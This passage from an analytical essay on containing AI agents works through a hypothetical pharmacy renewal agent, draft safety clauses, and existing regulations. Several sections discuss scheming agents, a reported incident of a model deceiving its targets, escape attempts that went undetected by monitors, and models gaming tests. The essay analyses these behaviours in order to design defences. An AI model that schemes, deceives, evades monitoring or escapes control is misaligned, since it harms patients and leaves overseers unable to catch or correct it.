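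Byrnes anticipated part of this, arguing that an AI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. An AI that reliably obeyed their spirit would need only one, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build that AI. This argument seems right for prohibitions the AI has to interpret, but less convincing for states that something else can measure and block. For example, a counter can enforce "No more than 300 approvals before a check", which leaves the agent nothing to interpret, but it can't enforce "Never mislead a pharmacist", which the agent has to interpret.

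A commenter who had built high-reliability computer systems proposed treating this as the problem of building reliable systems from unreliable parts. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behave well, they might outvote or restrain the others. Suppose three AIs vote on each decision and each has a 0.1% chance of voting for something harmful. If they fail independently, a harmful majority occurs in about 3 in a million decisions. If 30% of their failures have a common cause, it occurs in about 300 in a million. Copies of one model would probably produce harmful majorities even more often, because training gives them all the same aims. The commenter also acknowledged the problem of who watches the AIs that do the watching.

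Another reply was to control physical resources instead of behaviour. Engineers may not be able to predict what an AI will do, but they can build a reliable switch that cuts power to its data centre. The switch would be a strong link, but it would help only if someone knew when to use it and the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

All of this costs money. A commenter with experience of large cloud systems wrote that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement becomes far more expensive and slows the addition of new features. The commenter expected competitors to overtake any company that made those improvements.

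### Three ways an agent can go wrong

An agent can make a mistake, follow an attacker's instructions or pursue aims of its own. The same three measures apply in each case, but they achieve different things.

| | Limits on authority | Assuming the worst output | Enforcement outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent errs | Fewer kinds of mistake can reach a patient | Usually overstates the harm, because mistakes seldom all fall where they hurt most | Stops a run of mistakes at a fixed number |
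| An attacker steers the agent | The attacker gains only what the agent's account can do | Gives a realistic estimate of the harm | Works unless the attacker also controls the enforcing software |
| The agent pursues its own aims | The agent has less to work with, provided the designers know everything it can do | May understate the harm, because the agent may find abilities the designers missed | Works unless the agent can reach it or persuade people to relax it |

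The method gives its best assurance against an agent's mistakes. It still can't catch a mistake that stays within every limit and looks right to everyone, such as renewing a prescription when the doctor got the dose wrong at the start.

An attacker can do more harm than accidental errors would with the same number of bad approvals. The pharmacists' 30 random checks a day still let about 67 bad approvals through on average before they catch one. Accidental errors would fall mostly on ordinary medicines, but an attacker could aim all 67 at people taking blood thinners. A pharmacist should therefore review every approval of the most dangerous drugs, rather than a random sample. Gutfraind and Bier treat adaptive opponents as a separate problem for similar reasons. The attacker may also break into the counter or a pharmacist's account, so the designer has to work out the worst output again for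 each case.

An agent with its own goals could be as patient as an attacker and know as much as an insider. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a *scheming* AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such an agent might learn which bad approvals look plausible. If the pharmacists recognised only one in ten of them, the average number of bad approvals before the first catch would rise from 67 to 670. The agent might also behave perfectly for a year, until the managers gave it access to five hundred drugs because of its record. A good record is therefore a poor reason to grant more authority unless the worst output under the new permissions would also be tolerable.

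The agent's authority also includes its influence over people. A pharmacist who approves a case after reading the agent's summary has carried out an action that the agent couldn't take alone. AISI reported that in several of the July cases, human vigilance rather than a technical barrier made the difference between failure and success.

The July incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the three cases. No attacker steered Mythos 5, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to complete its assigned task, with reasoning biased towards whatever would let it continue. It was wrong about whether its targets were real, but it also tried to deceive them. The owner of a deployment may find it just as hard to tell a mistake from a hidden aim while the harm is happening. Limits that work whatever the cause are therefore more valuable than a response plan that depends on diagnosing it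 first.

### Monitors that see less

Many developers rely on a monitor, usually a second AI model, to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things good monitoring can detect. An unsanctioned strategy should be the hardest of these to see in any single action, so written reasoning matters most for detecting it.

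That reasoning is becoming less informative. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models can now solve much harder problems without writing out any steps. It also reports that in the most weakly guarded simulation, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also had access only to actions, and it caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex steps. AISI still considers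 monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Other evidence is mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) finds that training can make a model's written reasoning more useful to a monitor, but does not establish whether the gain survives further training or deliberate evasion.

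A mistaken agent can also mislead its monitor without meaning to. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The pharmacy's checker could fail the same way if it read the agent's explanation along with its decision.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that people can't contain what they can't see. The second claim is too strong for the simplest limits, since a counter stops approvals at 300 whether or not anyone can follow the agent's reasoning. But Verma's argument does apply to the pharmacy's recovery times, most of which start when someone discovers the failure, and to the search for ways around the counter, which the agent may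 find before people do.

Apollo Research says a developer must be able to show four things before it can safely continue: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so, that it never tried to during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it. Tests provide weaker evidence when models recognise them, and monitors provide weaker evidence when the models' reasoning is less informative. The pharmacy can't show any of the four by itself. It has to either trust the developer or limit the agent's authority so tightly that it hardly matters whether the four conditions hold.

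An agent that renews prescriptions can be tightly limited because it needs very little authority. Such limits are not possible for an agent that needs broad authority, such as one that runs a company or designs the next generation of AI models. Its worst permitted output has no countable limit, and people may not recognise a harmful result when they see it. Outside enforcement can still slow the agent down and record what it does, but the method does not ensure that any harm will stay small enough to repair.

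## A worked safety requirement for one deployment

The pharmacy's agent needs so little authority that its owner can write every limit on it as a rule an inspector could enforce. Khlaaf separates a *system requirement*, which states what a product should do, from a *safety requirement*, which limits the harm it may do to others. For a self-driving car, a system requirement might be to choose the right lane for a turn. A matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make a law-abiding driver brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An inspector can measure whether the car broke this requirement without knowing why it crossed the boundary.

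The eight clauses below limit harm from the pharmacy in the same way. They are inferences from the building practices described so far, and no regulator has adopted them.

### The eight clauses

1. *States and recovery times.* While any part is out of action or suspect, pharmacists shall decide every urgent request that reaches them on the day it arrives. If the agent fails, the owner shall restore basic service within 3 days and full service within 15. If the agent and the checker have been wrong together, the limits are 10 and 30 days. Automatic approval shall stop within an hour of anyone discovering a fault in either.
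2. *Assumed losses.* The service shall cope with the sudden loss, on a busy morning, of the agent, the checker, the database, the network or the pharmacists' queue, and of any group of these that depends on one supplier. No urgent patient may miss a dose, except that up to 2 may if the network fails. Of the other patients affected, at most 1% or 20, whichever is fewer, may miss one.
3. *Worst output.* The agent's account shall have permission only to read records and to approve or refer the day's requests, at an unchanged dose, for fifty listed drugs. A pharmacist shall decide every renewal of a drug that could kill a patient after one wrong decision.
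4. *Limits that trip first.* Software that the agent can't change shall pause automatic approval after every 300 approvals until a pharmacist has passed a random sample of 17. It shall hold any order more than twice the size of the last one and treat a missing answer as a refusal. It shall stop automatic approval if the database gives 30% fewer warnings than usual. When 100 cases are waiting, it shall start seven-day extensions for patients on the low-risk list.
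5. *Capacities that must outlast the limits.* With the agent approving 20 requests a minute, the log shall record every action and the stop control shall work. Staff shall be able to recall 300 orders in a day while also answering patients' calls. No pharmacist shall review more than 100 cases a day, and five more pharmacists shall be available from the fourth day of an outage. The agent's account shall have no means of altering the log, the counter, the stop control or the backups.
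6. *Diverse checks.* The owner shall list everything the agent and the checker share, and provide a check that doesn't depend on each item. On 1,000 mistakes that the agent has made in trials, the checker and the software rules together shall let through at most 15%.
7. *Tests.* Before launch and after any change, the owner shall run 20 trial days at each of six levels of database fault, from 0% to 50%, first with unreadable answers and then with plausible wrong ones. The service shall meet clause 1 at every level. For a new model version, the owner shall also replay the trial requests through the old and new versions, and a pharmacist shall read 100 randomly chosen decisions that changed. Staff shall rehearse every loss in clause 2 twice a year.
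8. *Revision.* Automatic approval shall stop if the model version, the agent's permissions or the list of drugs changes, and resume only when the owner has repeated the tests. The owner shall also repeat them if, for a month, requests average more than 2,200 a day or the service has fewer than four pharmacists. The owner shall record every near miss, and propose a change to these clauses after any breach.

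The 15% in clause 6 comes from assuming that the checker misses 30% of the agent's mistakes and that simple rules catch half of those. Both this figure and the limit of 20 patients should change with experience.

No clause mentions a particular model failure. For example, clause 4 would stop an oversized order whether the agent had misread a weekly dose or a receptionist had made a typo.

### Who verifies each clause

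Lee and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a government body or an accredited third party checks a safety case before approval, and a registry keeps each verified version. The pharmacy could use the same arrangement, with a state inspector and an independent auditor.

| Clause | Who verifies it | Evidence | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States and recovery times | Inspector | Times in the log, from real faults and rehearsals | An urgent request left undecided overnight, or a missed deadline |
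| 2. Assumed losses | Auditor, who chooses the day and the part | A count of patients who would have missed a dose | One patient more than the limit |
| 3. Worst output | Security tester, using the agent's own credentials | A list of every action the pharmacy's systems accepted | Any accepted action outside the clause, even if the agent never used it |
| 4. Limits that trip first | The same tester, with a program that approves everything in place of the agent | Counter readings and held orders | A 301st approval before a pharmacist passes the sample |
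| 5. Capacities | Inspector | A timed recall, a restored backup and the log from the tester's program | Fewer than 300 orders recalled, a gap in the log, or a pharmacist with 101 cases |
| 6. Diverse checks | Auditor, who keeps the test cases secret | The share of mistakes let through, and the list of shared items | More than 15%, or a shared item without a separate check |
| 7. Tests | Auditor | Raw results of every trial, including failures | Automatic approval by a version without complete trials |
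| 8. Revision | Inspector, each month | The tested conditions beside the current ones | Automatic approval that continues after a change |

None of these breaches requires harm to a patient, whereas most incidents that California's reporting law covers require harm. An inspector who found that the agent's credentials could edit records would already have grounds to stop the service.

A model that recognises a test could undermine the trials in clauses 6 and 7. The evidence for clauses 3, 4 and 5 would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

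### What existing texts require

The closest existing text is a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start or change a treatment. The system works from a fixed list of drugs, and pharmacists can send any of its renewals to a physician. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

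These stages are mostly process rules. The agreement also lists outcomes to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required levels for them. Doctronic must have a plan to minimise "both identified and unknown risks", which an inspector could read but not test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a later contract for an AI that prescribes acne treatments, uses "potential" instead of "unknown".

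If the physicians found no mistake in all 1,250 patients, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 0.24%. Even a rate just below that could mean nearly five mistakes a day at the pharmacy's volume. Doctronic's list also has more than 175 drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, physicians would see fewer than two cases per drug on average. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter rule of 250 decisions in each class of drug. The company may well follow it, but the agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

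The European Union's AI Act applies to far more systems and is much vaguer. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. These are outcomes, but the article doesn't define how to measure them. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and providers to declare their own accuracy figures. An inspector could hold a provider to its declared figure, but the provider chooses that figure.

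The article adds that technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system "safely interrupt its operation" in certain conditions. Stopping doesn't help a patient who needs insulin that night, so clause 1 also covers what must continue after the agent stops.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* puts medical devices in the later group, so the pharmacy would probably have until August 2028 if its agent counted as a medical device.

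ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, comes closer to addressing unpredicted failures. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets out this process but leaves the developer to choose and justify the acceptable level of risk. A search that finds nothing may mean that few hazards remain or that the developer searched badly.

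UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Philip Koopman, who commented on Waymo's blackout, led the drafting of the standard. It lists topics the case must address but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the product. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the case still hold once the product is in use. The monthly comparison under clause 8 has the same purpose, but the clause also specifies what happens when a condition changes.

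The White House accord of September 2026 applies to companies that develop models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a committee of the board. Most of this is process, but *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord also states an outcome, that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

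The six signatories have promised to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. The announcement doesn't specify what a control must achieve to meet the minimum. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The most useful standard for the pharmacy would be a duty to tell customers before changing a model, because clause 8 can't work without that information.

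### An update that changes advice for one group

Suppose 20 patients a day with weak kidneys ask to renew a diabetes medicine at a dose that has become too high for them. The old model refers them to a pharmacist. After an update, the model advises that the usual dose is fine and approves all 20 renewals. The checker misses 30% of the agent's mistakes, so six wrong approvals a day go through.

If the supplier announces the update, clause 8 stops automatic approval and clause 7 requires a comparison. The 20 fault-free trial days contain 40,000 requests, 400 of them from patients with weak kidneys. Suppose the new version decides those 400 differently, along with another 800 through ordinary variation. A pharmacist who reads 100 of the 1,200 changed decisions will see about 33 from patients with weak kidneys, a pattern that is hard to miss even if nobody thought of kidneys beforehand. A comparison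 of overall approval rates alone would show a change of only one percentage point.

If the supplier changes the model without notice, clause 8 doesn't take effect. The acne agreement requires integrity checks on software, but the pharmacy can't inspect a model that runs on its supplier's computers. It can only pay for a fixed version and trust the version number it receives.

Pharmacists then have to find the error by checking the random samples in clause 4. The samples cover about one approval in 18, so on average the first wrong approval the pharmacists check is the 18th, after three days. They may still miss the error, because the dose looks ordinary and matches the patient's last order. If they recognise only one in five of these errors, they will find the first after about 15 days and 90 wrong approvals. Clause 1 limits the harm only from that point, by stopping automatic approval within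 an hour.

### A correct agent with a corrupted database

Now suppose the agent works perfectly, but a faulty overnight import removes the warnings from 2% of the database's answers. In the invented trials described earlier, this level of corruption led to a dangerous approval on 3 days in 20, or about one day a week.

The draft handles this failure badly. The number of warnings falls too little to trip the alarm. The orders are normal in size and the queue is short. The checker uses the same database, so it agrees with the agent. The owner may have complied with clause 6 by adding the rule that sends any drug absent from the database to a pharmacist, but that rule doesn't help because the drugs are still listed and only their warnings are missing. A pharmacist who samples a dangerous approval might look up the combination in the same database and pass it. Even a pharmacist who always spotted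 the danger would take about four months, on average, to come across one of these cases.

Clause 3 gives some protection, because a pharmacist decides every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and may remember an interaction that the database has lost. To protect other patients, the owner should amend clause 6. Because of clause 2, the pharmacy already saves a copy of the database each night. If software repeated every check on a 30-day-old copy, it could refer any case where the old copy gives a warning and the live database doesn't. The software would catch the missing warnings on the first morning, but it would also refer a few cases where the editors had removed a warning on purpose.

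Some harm would still occur. The old copy doesn't help if a warning has been missing for more than 30 days or was never there. It also doesn't help if the patient's record is wrong. If the record omits a medicine, the software will search both copies using an incomplete list of medicines.

Doctronic compares two sources. Patients photograph their current label, and the system then queries Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records, for anything more recent. If Surescripts shows a different dose, the system sends the case to a physician. Neither source will show that a doctor told a patient in person to stop taking the medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should also require access to the patient's existing health record. The record might mention that conversation, but the system would then depend on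 another database that could be wrong.

### Errors too slow to trip a limit

The hardest case is a small error that harms people gradually. Suppose the six wrong kidney doses a day continue for a year because no pharmacist recognises them. If each renewal lasts three months, about 550 patients are taking too much of the medicine. None of them misses a dose or receives an unusually large order, and staff could recall six orders in minutes if they knew which ones were wrong. The service therefore meets its recovery times and stays within its limits all year.

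Records of harm might reveal the error eventually. Suppose 5% of such patients normally go into hospital each year, and the high dose raises this to 7%, adding 11 admissions to the usual 27 or so. Chance alone would produce such an excess in this group about one year in 50, so an analyst who looked would have reason to investigate. But among all 60,000 patients, about 3,000 would go into hospital anyway, and that number could easily vary by 100, so the 11 extra admissions would not stand out.

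The analyst would therefore have to examine separate groups of patients. With 50 groups, an average of one a year would look this bad by chance, and a pharmacist would have to investigate each false alarm. The pharmacy would also need hospital data, which it may not receive.

A ninth clause could limit how long each patient is exposed to an error, even if nobody detects it: *No automatic renewal shall take effect more than 12 months after a clinician last reviewed the treatment with the patient.* Ordinary software can check the dates, and a single automatic renewal past the limit would be a breach. The Doctronic agreement similarly limits the number of refills before a patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

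This clause moves work to doctors, and serious harm can occur within a year. It also fails if the doctor relies on the agent's summary or has the same mistaken belief about the dose. Still, it gives someone outside the pharmacy a reason to reconsider each treatment from the beginning, which the other eight clauses don't do.

### A simpler rule for a small clinic

The draft would be expensive for a small clinic because most of the tests cost the same however few patients it has. Suppose a clinic has one pharmacist and receives 40 renewal requests a day, or 10,000 a year. If its agent is wrong 1% of the time, as the pharmacy's is, the clinic would need ten years of requests to collect the 1,000 mistakes in clause 6.

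Suppose outside testers and auditors charge $30,000 a year. That is about 4 cents per renewal at the pharmacy but $3 at the clinic. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic charged patients $4 per renewal, which the company said covered identity checks and retrieving records. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month. A clinic charging similar prices would have little room for another $3 per renewal.

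The clinic might still save money. If the agent approved 34 of the 40 requests without help, the pharmacist would gain about 680 hours a year, worth about $48,000 at $70 an hour. But the tests would use up most of that, and the clinic would also have to pay for standby staff and the software that enforces the limits.

A prescriptive rule would be much cheaper:

*The agent may prepare a renewal at an unchanged dose for any of fifty listed drugs. A pharmacist shall open the original order and approve the renewal before it leaves. No pharmacist shall approve more than 100 a day.*

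The clinic's pharmacist could read all 40 requests in a little over three hours. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon by comparing the log of opened orders with the log of approvals. The clinic would not need a counter or trial days, but it would still need an arrangement with another clinic for days when its pharmacist was ill.

Utah's pilot began with a rule much like this one. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the office to suspend the pilot. The state replied, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician still approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

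The simple rule depends heavily on the pharmacist's attention. If the pharmacist recognised only 20% of the wrong kidney doses, 80% would go out, whereas the checker misses 30%. The clinic could also use a checker if the pharmacist formed a judgement before seeing its answer.

Fifty clinics that used the same agent could also share the cost of testing it. An auditor would run the trials once, at $600 per clinic or 6 cents per renewal, and each clinic would only have to show that its own staff, permissions and fallbacks met the clauses. Any error the auditor missed would affect all fifty clinics.

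For a single clinic, the prescriptive rule is better as long as its pharmacist can read every request. If requests rose above 100 a day, the clinic would have to hire another pharmacist or adopt the longer requirement.
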